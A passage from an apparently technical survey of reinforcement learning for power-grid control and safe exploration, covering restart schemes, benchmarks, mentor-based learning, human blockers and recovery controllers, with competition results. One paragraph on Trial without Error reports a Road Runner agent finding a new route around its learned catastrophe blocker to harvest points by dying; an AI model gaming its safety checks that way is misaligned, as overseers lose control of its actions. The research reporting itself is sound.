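Tavakoli and colleagues tried three rules for choosing the states from which to restart. With each rule, 10 per cent of the training steps came from restarted episodes and the rest from ordinary ones. The first rule sampled evenly from recently visited states, and the second favoured states where the agent's value estimate had been most wrong. The third, meant for tasks in which success is rare, saved the agent's best episodes and restarted from states within them.

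The second rule seems well suited to blackouts. If the agent values a state at 100 and the grid then blacks out, the target is 1 and the error is 99. At the setting used in the experiments, the program would choose this state about six times as often as one with an error of 1. Once the agent has learned that the state is worth 1, the error there disappears and the largest error is at the state before it. The restarts would therefore move back from states where nothing can be done towards the decision that caused the blackout.

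The agents were tested from the ordinary starting states. The first two rules helped a little on an easy running task and much more on a humanoid, where the even choice did better than the error-based one. The third rule had the clearest effect, on a robot arm that had to throw a ball into a target area. The standard agent learned nothing useful in 80 per cent of its runs, while the agent with restarts learned in all 42 and hit the target in just under half of its attempts. Restarts helped the agent exploit a first lucky hit but didn't produce it, and these figures exclude the roughly nine in ten runs in which no such hit came early in training.

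Changing the starting states introduces less bias than making storms more frequent, as in the earlier example. More frequent storms would teach the agent the wrong odds unless the designer weighted the results, but starting an episode just after a storm has taken out a line doesn't change the odds of the next storm. The agent gets practice with a damaged grid without learning that damage is common, so Tavakoli and colleagues use no weights.

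Some bias remains if the agent uses a neural network. Extra practice in one group of states makes the network more accurate there, but possibly less accurate in the states that matter in ordinary operation. Tavakoli and colleagues recommend still starting some episodes from the ordinary starting states and using a network large enough for the whole task. The average return over the restarted episodes does not measure normal performance, so researchers have to test the agent from the ordinary starting states.

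### Practising where runs are lost

Another approach is to restart the agent where it loses most often. *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tests this on a card game in which a run takes several hundred decisions and most losses come late. In an early measurement, the last boss fight of the third act accounted for 7 per cent of one character's decisions but 59 per cent of its losses.

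The simulator can rebuild any state exactly by starting from the same random seed and repeating the same actions. About half of the training episodes start from a rebuilt state. The program divides the game into twelve situations and selects among them according to recent losses. A loss in a fight counts 65 per cent towards that fight and 35 per cent towards the start of the act, where the player began collecting the cards used in the fight.

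Within a situation, the program prefers states with an uncertain outcome. If $q$ is the estimated probability of losing from a saved state, its weight is

$$w = 0.1 + 4q(1-q).$$

A state from which the agent loses half the time has a weight of 1.1, and one from which it loses 99 per cent of the time has a weight of 0.14. On a power grid, this rule would keep the agent from practising much on unviable states.

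Chen and Xie trained 18 agents from scratch to compare ordinary starts, restarts spread evenly over the twelve situations, and restarts chosen according to the losses. For one character, win rates averaged 7.0 per cent with ordinary starts, 7.0 per cent with even restarts and 10.6 per cent with loss-based restarts. Loss-based restarts beat even restarts in all three pairs of runs. For the other character, the corresponding rates were 5.6, 5.2 and 5.6 per cent, so restarting brought no clear benefit. With only three runs for each method and character, the size of the gain is uncertain.

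Counting losses can also lead a player to practise the wrong stage, as Chen and Xie show with a game of two consecutive stages. The player passes the first stage in 60 per cent of runs and the second in 50 per cent of the runs that reach it, and so wins 30 per cent of all runs. Out of 100 runs, 40 end in the first stage and 30 in the second, so counting losses favours practising the first. But raising the first stage's pass rate by ten percentage points increases the win rate to 35 per cent, while the same improvement in the second increases it to 36 per cent.

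Restarting training at the deadliest point did no better. At the highest difficulty, the game ends with two boss fights in a row, and Chen and Xie tried a training scheme that restarted from the second. With the scheme, one character won 141 of 1,024 test games, compared with 138 after the same amount of training without it. The other won 102, compared with 138 without it. The scheme also added a reward for each fight and repeated every fight four times, so the restarts may not be the only cause of these differences.

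Tavakoli and colleagues describe an earlier method that goes from easy starts to hard ones, beginning close to the goal and moving the start further away as the agent improves. Keeping a grid running has no goal state, but a designer could do something similar by starting a few hours before the end of a scenario and then moving the start back towards midnight.

### Setting the start of a grid episode

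Grid2Op has the controls for most of these methods. Users can set the probability of drawing each scenario, and the documentation suggests adjusting these probabilities during training to favour scenarios the agent struggles with. According to the release notes, version 1.10.2 let users set the grid's initial state at a reset, for example with one line already disconnected. Version 1.10.3 added "init ts", which skips to a later step, and "max step", which limits the length of the episode.

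Suppose an agent blacks out the grid at step 1,200 of a scenario. To let the agent practise that situation again, the designer can load the same scenario, skip to step 1,188, an hour before the blackout, and disconnect the lines that were out at the time. If the designer also stops the episode after a few hours, the agent should treat that as a truncation.

The result differs slightly from the original situation because the reset clears the record of how long each line has been overloaded, and skipping ahead doesn't repeat the agent's changes to generators. Replaying the whole episode with the same random seed and actions, as Chen and Xie do, should avoid both problems. Recent versions would run 1,188 steps on a 118-substation grid in about a second.

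Each of these starting states has to be a working grid. With the detachment option, an agent can practise running a grid with some customers disconnected, but an episode can't begin in a complete blackout because the solver would have no flows to calculate.

### Starting from a failed calculation

*RestoreBench* (Mansutti, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) starts where a Grid2Op episode would stop. It gives a language model a grid for which the solver finds no solution and asks it to make the grid solvable again. The cause is always a shortage of reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that supports the voltage. The model has at most ten moves, in which it can change a generator's voltage setting, switch equipment that supplies or absorbs reactive power, or adjust a transformer. It may not cut demand or switch lines.

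The benchmark has 46 cases on each of two test grids. The researchers created them by raising demand in one area until the solver failed, then raising it a little more. They kept only cases that a search program could repair within the ten moves.

A failed calculation gives no flows or voltages, so the model needs some other way to tell whether a move has helped. The benchmark reduces all demand step by step until the solver works again. If $\lambda^*$ is the largest share of demand for which it finds an acceptable solution, the grid's overstress is

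$$\sigma = \frac{1}{\lambda^*} - 1.$$

A grid that works at up to 80 per cent of demand has an overstress of 0.25. If a move raises this share to 90 per cent, the overstress falls to 0.11. This drop gives the model a signal of progress, even though the calculation at full demand still fails. Grid2Op's "done" flag gives an agent no such information. A designer could use a similar measure to distinguish a grid that nearly works from one that is far from working.

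This feedback made a large difference. On the 89-node grid, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 83 per cent of the cases when it had to plan every move in advance and 100 per cent when it could test its moves and see the results. Claude Opus 5 rose from 48 to 100 per cent. DeepSeek V3.2 reached only 63 per cent with the tools, often because it failed to submit its move in the required form. Mansutti and colleagues ran each combination of model and case only once.

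The task is still much easier than ending a blackout. Demand stays constant while the model works, and a repair counts as a success even if some voltages remain outside their normal range. In most cases, a real operator could also shed load.

### Restoring power after a blackout

Restoring power to customers after an outage is a sequential decision problem, and reinforcement learning researchers have studied it separately from preventing outages. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) found only limited work on restoration under safety limits. Most of the newer studies cover local distribution grids rather than transmission grids.

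In ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin (2026), in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience*, a storm or other disaster has cut a local grid off from the main one. The agent has to supply the most important customers from small generators, batteries, wind and sun. Leaving out a penalty for bad voltages, its reward at each step is

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\,p_{i,t} \;-\; \mu \sum_i w_i \max(p_{i,t-1} - p_{i,t},\, 0).$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the power that customer $i$ receives, $w_i$ is that customer's priority, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for cutting off power that the agent had already restored. Reconnecting a hospital ten steps sooner earns ten more steps of reward. The agent therefore learns from the size and length of the outage, which it can't do when a blackout ends the episode.

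A different reward can weaken the incentive to hurry. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) rewards its agents for each increase in restored power. Without discounting, reconnecting a customer adds the same amount to the return at step 1 as at step 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the nine-step delay reduces that amount by about 9 per cent.

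ul Abdeen and colleagues trained their agent on many different outages so that it could adapt quickly to a new one. It needed two to four practice episodes, compared with 15 to 20 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and it reduced the average length of customers' outages by 27 to 41 per cent compared with the other methods tested.

But each episode starts after someone has already re-energised the network and synchronised its generators, so the agent never practises a black start, the restarting of a dead grid without outside power. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning methods for that stage. For the separate problem of assigning repair crews after storms, Amani, Ardali and Kargarian (2026) trained an agent that left less demand unserved than standard planning methods did (*Event-Driven Deep RL Dispatcher for Post-Storm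 Distribution System Restoration*).

Even a simulator of power restoration can hide the consequences of a mistake. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) uses several language models to choose which customers to reconnect, which lines to repair and which generators to start. If an action overloads a line or the solver fails, the simulator returns the grid to its state before the action. The system first tests its plans on a copy of the grid, which an operator could also do. But an agent that learned by trial and error in this simulator would learn that a bad switching action does no lasting damage.

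A designer could connect the two kinds of training. If a restoration agent has learned the value of a partly dark grid, a prevention agent could use that value, instead of zero, in its target at a blackout. The prevention agent would then learn to treat losing one town as less serious than losing the region, and a quick recovery as better than a slow one. Both agents would need to measure reward in the same units, and the simulator would have to report which customers still had power.

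### Retrying without repairing the scene

Practising after a failure is simpler with robots, because the results of the mistake remain on the table. After a failed attempt, *FAR* (Failure-Aware Retry; Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) returns the robot arm to its starting position but leaves the objects where they ended up. Lerousseau's grid simulator instead repaired the grid after a blackout and left the demand almost unchanged.

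The robot first learns from human demonstrations, which rarely include a knocked-over can or a dropped object, so it often repeats its mistake when it tries again. After a failure, FAR identifies the movements during which the robot's value estimate fell most. It generates alternatives, keeps those with the highest estimated value, and briefly retrains the robot to prefer them. This takes 1.5 to 3 seconds. During the next attempt, FAR also adds small random changes to the movements.

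Hao and colleagues allowed up to five attempts at each simulated task. The table shows the average success rates.

| Tasks | One attempt | Plain retries | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks from ManiSkill and RoboSuite | 47.0% | 59.1% | 63.4% |
| Three tasks from RoboMimic | 52.2% | 64.9% | 70.9% |

Around 70 per cent of the improvement came from the extra attempts alone. On a real robot arm, with up to three attempts at each of three tasks, FAR raised the success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points over a single attempt. After each attempt, a person told the robot whether it had succeeded.

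On a subset of the simulated tasks, the robot succeeded 68 per cent of the time when it simply retried without learning, and 75 per cent with the full method. When Hao and colleagues removed the preferred alternatives and trained the robot only against its failed movements, success fell to 61 per cent, lower than with plain retries.

The successful recoveries also served as new training data, so the robot improved more per full reset. But additional attempts helped less and less, and a retry is useful only while the task is still possible.

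## Learning when a failure cannot be undone

Restarts and retries both assume that something can return the system to an earlier state. A simulator always can, but a grid operator can't return to the moment before a blackout, and a robot that has broken a glass can't practise with that glass again. Without a reset, an agent may have no safe way to find out which actions are dangerous, however long it learns.

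### What a reset buys

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action a gives a reward of 0.5 and changes nothing, so the agent can choose again at the next step. Action b is permanent. In one possible world, it leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the other, it leads to a trap, a bad state that the agent can never leave, where the reward is always 0. The two worlds look the same until the agent tries b, so the agent cannot learn which one it is in by taking action a, even a million times.

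An agent that knew its world would earn 1 per step in the good one and 0.5 in the bad one. Let $q$ be the probability that an agent without this knowledge ever tries b. Over an endless run, its average loss per step is

$$0.5\,q \ \text{ in the bad world}, \qquad 0.5\,(1-q) \ \text{ in the good world}.$$

The two losses add up to 0.5, so the larger is at least 0.25. The agent can do no better than toss a coin, and its loss does not shrink with experience as it would in an ordinary learning problem.

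With resets, the agent can try b for one episode. If b is good, the agent keeps choosing it. If b is bad, the agent loses 0.5 per step until the reset and then returns to a. Averaged over 1,000 episodes of equal length, that loss is 0.0005 per step. If the result of b were partly random, the agent would need more than one trial, but the trials would still make up a shrinking share of its experience.

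A larger failure penalty cannot replace the reset, because it makes the agent avoid b without helping it learn whether b is harmful. If the penalty for b in the bad world is 1,000 per step instead of 0.5, the best $q$ falls to about 0.0005, and the agent gives up nearly all of the possible gain in the good world.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem and classifies earlier theory by how it avoids the difficulty. Most of it assumes that the agent can make up for any error, either because someone resets it periodically or because it can reach every state from every other. Some researchers instead compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that measure, an agent that has fallen into the trap performs perfectly, since every action there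 gives a reward of 0. A grid controller judged in this way could black out a region and still score perfectly if it then ran the blacked-out network as well as possible.

Few grid failures are strictly traps, because power normally comes back. But for an agent that has to perform well this month, an outage of more than a month has much the same effect as a trap.

### Keeping a way back

An agent could try to explore only states from which it can still return. Moldovan and Abbeel developed this idea in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) after observing that most exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Most physical systems violate this assumption. For example, a crashed helicopter can't fly back to its starting point.

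Their method requires a second policy for the return journey. The agent explores from a home state until it receives a recall command at a random time. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.99$, the helicopter must land safely in at least 99 per cent of recalls.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why simpler definitions fail. A list of forbidden states is not enough, because the danger can depend on how often the agent visits a state. If each visit carries a 10 per cent risk of never returning, the chance of getting home falls to 35 per cent after ten visits. Knowing that one of two routes leads back is not enough either, if the agent doesn't know which one.

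Averaging over the possible worlds is also misleading. Suppose the only way back depends on a circuit breaker that either always works or never works, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds half the time, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get back eventually. In reality, it has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck forever.

Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can solve all large problems efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use the averaged model but subtract a correction for uncertainty at every step. In the breaker example, the correction is 0.5 per attempt, which lowers the estimated chance of return from 1 to 0. The true chance is 0.5, so the estimate is cautious, and the agent may avoid places it could have explored. The method handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 squares and explored better than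 standard methods in tests that included a map of Martian terrain.

The requirement to return rules out every permanent change, including harmless ones. In the two-world example, it rules out b even in the good world, because the agent cannot return from there either. It can also allow dangers that the agent would survive. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested a simulated rover on a Martian area of 120 by 70 metres. A version that checked only for safe steps soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target, while a version that checked only for a way back treated every place as reachable. The full method checked both and explored more than 80 per cent of the safely reachable area. It left out some safe ground near a crater because it had too little data there to classify it as safe.

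These methods still need some prior knowledge, such as how the terrain at one point relates to the terrain nearby. An agent that starts without this knowledge has to get it from somewhere else.

### Asking a mentor

In the two-world example, an agent could ask someone who knows whether b is safe, and one answer would tell it as much as a trial episode. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent would have to ask. At each step, the agent either acts by itself or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. The agent never observes how risky its actions are.

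If $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, the probability of surviving all $T$ steps is the product

$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T.$$

This is a much stricter standard than a low average risk. An agent that runs a 1 per cent risk at each of 10,000 steps has almost no chance of surviving them all. The total extra risk compared with the mentor therefore has to approach zero as the task gets longer. The agent should also ask the mentor for help in a smaller and smaller share of steps.

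Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is impossible in general. They divide the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that asks only 1,000 questions in a million steps has to guess in at least nine tenths of the sections. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 1 in 50,000, even though the mentor would never cause one.

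The positive result needs two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the absence of catastrophes. The other, called local generalization, is that advice remains nearly right in similar situations. In symbols, if $m(s)$ is the mentor's action in state $s$, then for any other state $s'$

$$\left|\,\mu_t(s, m(s)) - \mu_t(s, m(s'))\,\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert,$$

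where $\lVert s - s' \rVert$ is the distance between the two states and $L$ is a fixed number.

The agent keeps a weighted collection of policies that the mentor might be following and uses it to propose an action. It looks for an earlier state in which the mentor chose that action. If the nearest such state is further than a threshold $\varepsilon$ from the current one, the agent asks for help and does what the mentor does. Otherwise it carries out its own proposal. It also occasionally asks for help at random so that it can improve the weights.

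The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the added risk from each mistake to $L\varepsilon$. With $L = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, each mistake adds at most 0.001, so 20 mistakes add at most 0.02.

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still do its job badly. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent with only one attempt could also earn a high reward, and the 2025 paper proved that it can. The proof splits the gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's into two parts, one from ending up in worse states and one from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. An algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe keeps both parts small. According to Plaut and colleagues, earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask the mentor about every one.

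### What the guarantee needs

Self-sufficiency can take a very long time. If $n$ numbers describe the state, the limits on both the total shortfall and the number of questions grow with the number of steps roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

Ignoring constant factors, the share of steps at which the agent asks for help falls to a tenth only after $10^{2n+2}$ steps. At five minutes a step, that takes 35 days if the agent observes one number, nine and a half years if it observes two, and about 950 years if it observes three. An agent on even a small test grid may observe hundreds. The formula is a worst-case bound, so a real agent might need to ask far less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set of recorded data could improve the bounds considerably.

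The agent must also measure exactly how unfamiliar a situation is, which is still an unsolved problem in machine learning. On a power grid, a line at 99 per cent of its limit looks much like one at 101 per cent, but the protection equipment will eventually disconnect only the second. Plaut and colleagues respond to a similar objection about spots on X-rays that a good description of the state would place such cases far apart. But to construct such a description, a designer would need to know roughly where the danger begins.

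The theorem measures the agent's performance against the mentor's. If the mentor wrongly prefers action a in the good world, the agent can copy this choice forever and lose 0.5 per step with no measured shortfall. The mentor also has to answer before the agent acts, so the agent has no time to ask about a cascade that starts and finishes within one step.

### A human who blocks dangerous actions

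*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) uses Atari games to test a scheme in which a human watches every step, so the agent doesn't have to decide when to ask for help. The human blocks any catastrophic action before it takes effect. The game receives a safe action instead, and the agent receives a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the human's decisions takes over the blocking permanently.

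An agent without this protection caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games. A catastrophe meant moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, and shooting the agent's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. The protected agents caused none in either game and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, protection reduced catastrophes from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate them.

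In Road Runner, an agent can earn extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote that was chasing it. The blocker had probably been trained on few similar frames, and deaths rose almost to the rate without a blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker cut the average death rate twentyfold.

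Saunders and colleagues also tried removing the blocker after the human phase and relying on a large penalty. These agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong the cause was forgetting, the same problem that intrinsic fear was designed to solve. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers stopped further learning and made the agent always take its most probable action, it stopped attempting catastrophes.

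The human in these experiments could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment, and so needed no skill at the game. A power grid, however, can become unviable several steps before it blacks out, and a supervisor who waits until the blackout is imminent will be too late.

Human labour is the other obstacle. The time needed is

$$C = t \times \rho \times N,$$

where $t$ is the time to judge one observation, $N$ is the number of catastrophic examples the network needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to a little over four hours. But the agent soon learned to avoid catastrophes, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the human had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, Saunders and colleagues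 estimate at least a year.

For a grid that fails once every 20 million steps, as in the earlier example, a supervisor working at the speed of the Pong experiment would have to watch for about 61 years without a break to collect 120 examples of failure.

### Learning how to undo an action

The agent can do some of this supervision itself if it learns to return to its starting state. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for robots in which one policy attempts the task and a second learns to reset the robot. The two take turns, so a person has to intervene only when the reset fails.

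The return policy also acts as a safety check. Before each action, the program looks up the policy's value estimate for that action. If the policy earns 1 for getting back and 0 otherwise, this value is the estimated probability of a successful return. When the value falls below a threshold, the program cancels the action and starts the return early. Moldovan and Abbeel calculated the chance of return from a prior belief about the world, whereas here the agent learns it from experience, so the method comes with no guarantee.

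In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck with half the usual number of manual resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth of the usual number and also earned more reward, probably because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

The estimates are least reliable in states the robot has rarely visited. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 value functions and cancelled an action if the lowest estimate fell below the threshold. On the pushing task, a robot with a single value function failed to learn and still needed many manual resets. In the grid world, an agent under this rule stopped exploring at high thresholds and never solved the task.

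Learning to return also gives a robot more practice. In another experiment, the task was to swing a ball into a cup. A robot that never reset kept the ball in the cup once it had caught it, since that earned the highest reward, and never became good at catching. The robot with a return policy kept taking the ball out and trying again.

The method assumes that the robot can return from at least one of the states that earn the highest reward. It also counts every manual reset as equally bad, though Eysenbach and colleagues point out that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. The experiments were all in simulation.

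### Training with a recovery controller

A robot that spills water or breaks glass can't undo the damage by returning its arm to the starting position. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such accidents on a real robot arm by preparing safeguards before it started exploring. They gave it recordings of successful attempts, recoveries from near-failures, and failures. To record the failures, a person deliberately steered the robot into ones it was likely to cause by itself. Collecting all the recordings took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

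From these recordings, a network called a world model learns to predict the next few states and whether any of them is a failure. During further training, the robot's task policy proposes each action, and the world model estimates the discounted probability of failure over the next few steps. If that estimate exceeds a limit, a separate recovery policy chooses the action instead. The task policy keeps learning, but the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed.

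The three tasks were pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf without letting it roll out of bounds. Over 50 training episodes per task, the robot had 73.1 per cent fewer failures than the same learner without protection. Its average return rose by 11.3 per cent during training. The unprotected learner's return rose by about 15 per cent, but from a lower start, and it finished ahead in only one task. Protection therefore doesn't seem to have reduced performance much, although 50 episodes are too few to be sure.

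In simulation, failures fell by 43.6 per cent on average over a million steps, but the protected robot still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes, depending on the task. The world model mattered most when the ball was rolling. When a simpler network that estimated long-term risk directly replaced it, the robot failed in 92 per cent more episodes of the football task.

Handing control to a recovery policy causes a problem for learning, because the agent may learn to depend on it. Suppose a walking robot leans too far, a recovery controller catches it, and the episode ends with a high return. For the steps the controller took, some methods record the action the agent proposed rather than the one the controller carried out, so the agent gets credit for the lean.

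Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, corrected this by excluding the controller's steps from the policy update. The agent updates its policy parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \sum_{k \in K} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\right].$$

Here $J$ is the expected return of the agent and the controller together, $G$ is the return of one episode, and $K$ is the set of steps at which the robot was inside the safe region, where the agent has control. The update makes each action inside the region more or less likely according to the return, which includes rewards received after the controller stepped in. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that this gives the correct direction on average, because the probabilities of the controller's choices don't depend on $\theta$. Importance sampling, the reweighting used for rare events,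 fails here if the controller always makes the same choice in the same state, because the weights need a probability density that such a controller doesn't have.

SafeExplorer continues the episode when the controller intervenes, but the robot receives no task reward during the intervention. If the controller takes 20 steps to bring the robot back to a state worth 100, the state in which the controller took over is worth $0.99^{20} \times 100$, or about 82. Leaving the safe region therefore lowers the agent's discounted return by about 18, and a fall lowers it much more. The agent also learns to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

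The table shows the average number of falls across ten training runs on each of three simulated robots, including a version of HalfCheetah that can fall. The last column also includes falls during the recovery controller's training.

| Robot | Falls, standard learner | Falls, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction with controller's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
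| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 (four legs) | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

SafeExplorer earned at least as much reward as the standard learner. On Ant it earned 2,698, compared with 259 for the standard learner and 1,530 for the better of two constrained learning algorithms. Ant's recovery controller was the weakest, and 8.7 per cent of its interventions ended in a fall. Copying only the successful recoveries was crucial on Ant, where versions without this rule reached the target reward in at most two of ten runs.

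Using a controller that fails too often can be worse than using none. On another walking robot, such controllers led to about three times as many falls as standard training. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a controller succeeds before relying on it.

The last column of the table matters most for a system that can't be reset. The recovery controllers learned in a simulator by falling and being reset to random starting positions. SafeExplorer moves many of the failures to this earlier stage, which helps if the simulator is accurate or if many agents can share one controller. With the controller switched off after training, Ant still walked well, but Go1 did worse than with it, so the controller has to remain available.

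### Little evidence of where failure begins

An agent that is kept from failing gets little evidence of where failure begins. When a supervisor blocks a switching action, nobody finds out whether the grid would have survived it. If every blocked action counts as dangerous, an overcautious rule is never corrected, because nobody sees that some of the actions it blocks are safe. The mentor in Plaut and colleagues' theory has the same effect, because the agent sees what the mentor does but not what other actions would have led to.

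Each of the practical methods needs examples of failure. The classifier in *Trial without Error* learned from an untrained agent that still often attempted catastrophic actions. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their robot can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Li and colleagues staged failures, and they left the recovery policy fixed during training on the real robot because there was too little failure data to improve it.

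A long record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If an agent runs a grid for 1,000 days without a blackout, then at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the daily risk could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or about one blackout a year. If operators intervened during those days, the record covers the agent and the operators together, and the agent alone might do much worse.

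Near misses can supply some of the missing information. An agent can learn something about a line's limit when the line overloads briefly and recovers without an outage. Plaut and colleagues' model doesn't include bad but survivable experiences, so they mention learning from them as a subject for future work.

For a grid, the designer can also run each blocked action on a simulated copy and see whether the copy fails. This could produce thousands of labelled examples without risk to any customer, and would show which of the supervisor's interventions were unnecessary. But the agent would learn what counts as failure in the simulator, including Grid2Op's strict rule that any split of the grid is a failure. Damage that the simulator doesn't model, such as a line weakened by repeated overheating, would never appear in the examples.

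## How long trained agents keep simulated grids running

Researchers usually judge a grid agent by how long it avoids a game over. They report either the survival time or a competition score that also counts operating costs. Agents can run a 14-substation test grid for most of a month, but they do much worse on larger grids. Much of their success comes from hand-written rules and short simulations.

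### What the two measures count

Survival time is the number of steps before a game over, and researchers often give it as a share of the scenario's length. In a month-long scenario of 8,064 steps, for example, an agent with a survival time of 0.25 lasts a week on average.

Average survival can hide how often an agent fails. Suppose one agent completes eight of ten month-long scenarios and fails immediately in the other two, while another fails in all ten after about 22 days. Both have an average survival of about 0.8, but the second blacks out the grid five times as often. The share of completed scenarios shows this difference. Neither measure shows what would happen after a scenario ends, so an agent that would have lasted five weeks gets the same result as one that would have lasted five years.

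The 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network competition based its score on the cost of operating the grid, including a charge for a blackout. The organisers rescaled this cost for each scenario so that an immediate blackout scores −100, never acting scores 0, completing the scenario scores 80, and completing it with a further 20 per cent cut in operating cost scores 100. This is the scale used earlier to compare agents trained with and without an opponent.

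The zero point therefore varies by scenario. Marot and colleagues found that agents sometimes lost up to 20 points for failing only a few steps earlier, and suggested making the scale less steep around zero.

Unlike survival time, the score includes what the agent spent on changing generators' output. Neither measure reflects the size of an outage, because the simulator doesn't calculate how many customers lose power.

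Survival times from different studies are also hard to compare. On the same 14-substation grid, a controller that never acts lasted about 1,685 steps in tests by van der Sar et al. It averaged 998 and 647 steps in two sets of ten scenarios chosen by Fabrizio et al. An agent that lasts 1,500 steps could therefore do better or worse than a controller that never acts, depending on the scenarios.

### The 2020 competition

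The 2020 competition had more than 300 participants and two tracks, each with 24 week-long test scenarios. On the robustness track, an opponent disconnected lines on a grid of 36 substations. On the adaptability track, agents ran the full 118-substation grid without an opponent, but they didn't know the shares of renewable energy in advance.

A team from Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 for robustness and 51.06 for adaptability. The practical maximum was 80, since nobody earned points for lower costs. Omnes and colleagues reported 61.1 for the same agent on the robustness task.

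In nine of the 24 test weeks on the robustness track, every agent, including the winner, blacked out the grid. Most of these weeks were in winter, when demand was highest. Marot and colleagues judged that an agent could have survived four of the nine by regrouping connections, and three more by also changing generators' output. They considered the last two nearly impossible without other measures, such as load shedding. This classification is rough, because they also thought a human could probably have handled the attack that ended the winner's run in one of those two.

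On the adaptability track, all the agents failed in seven scenarios, each with at least 27 per cent renewable energy. Three of these began with so many overloads that the agents had no chance to prepare.

Four of the top five teams on each track used reinforcement learning. Their agents used the learned policy to propose several actions, then simulated the effect of those actions on the current grid before choosing one. The simulation can show that an action would immediately overload a line, but it can't predict an attack or the exact future demand.

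Agents also relied heavily on hand-written rules. Besides doing nothing while every line was well below its limit, they typically reconnected lines when allowed and restored the substations to their original arrangement when possible. All the teams reduced the number of possible switching actions from more than 70,000 to at most 1,000.

The runner-up for adaptability used no learning. Its program simulated actions from an ordered list of 200 and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. A similar program came fifth for robustness with 41.38, 18 points behind Baidu but only three behind the learned agent in third place, so learning alone did not guarantee a large advantage.

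Two teams' development records show more directly how much learning added. The Huawei team first built an agent that chose actions by simulation and scored between 40 and 45. A neural network trained to imitate this agent scored about 40, and further reinforcement learning raised that to nearly 50. Baidu gained about ten points in the final days by switching to an evolutionary method, which tries many altered versions of a network and keeps the best. Marot and colleagues say the switch overcame the high variance in the agent's reward and value estimates, a problem that rare, severe failures make worse.

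Van der Sar and colleagues report similarly mixed results in later competitions. The 2022 winner combined learning with a search several steps ahead. The second-placed team used brute-force search because its learned agents did no better, and the third used no learning. In 2023, the top two teams used learned agents together with a conventional optimisation program for the generators.

### Learning against one-step lookahead

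Competition entries differ in too many ways to show what learning contributes. Van der Sar and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on the 14-substation grid with about 100 month-long scenarios.

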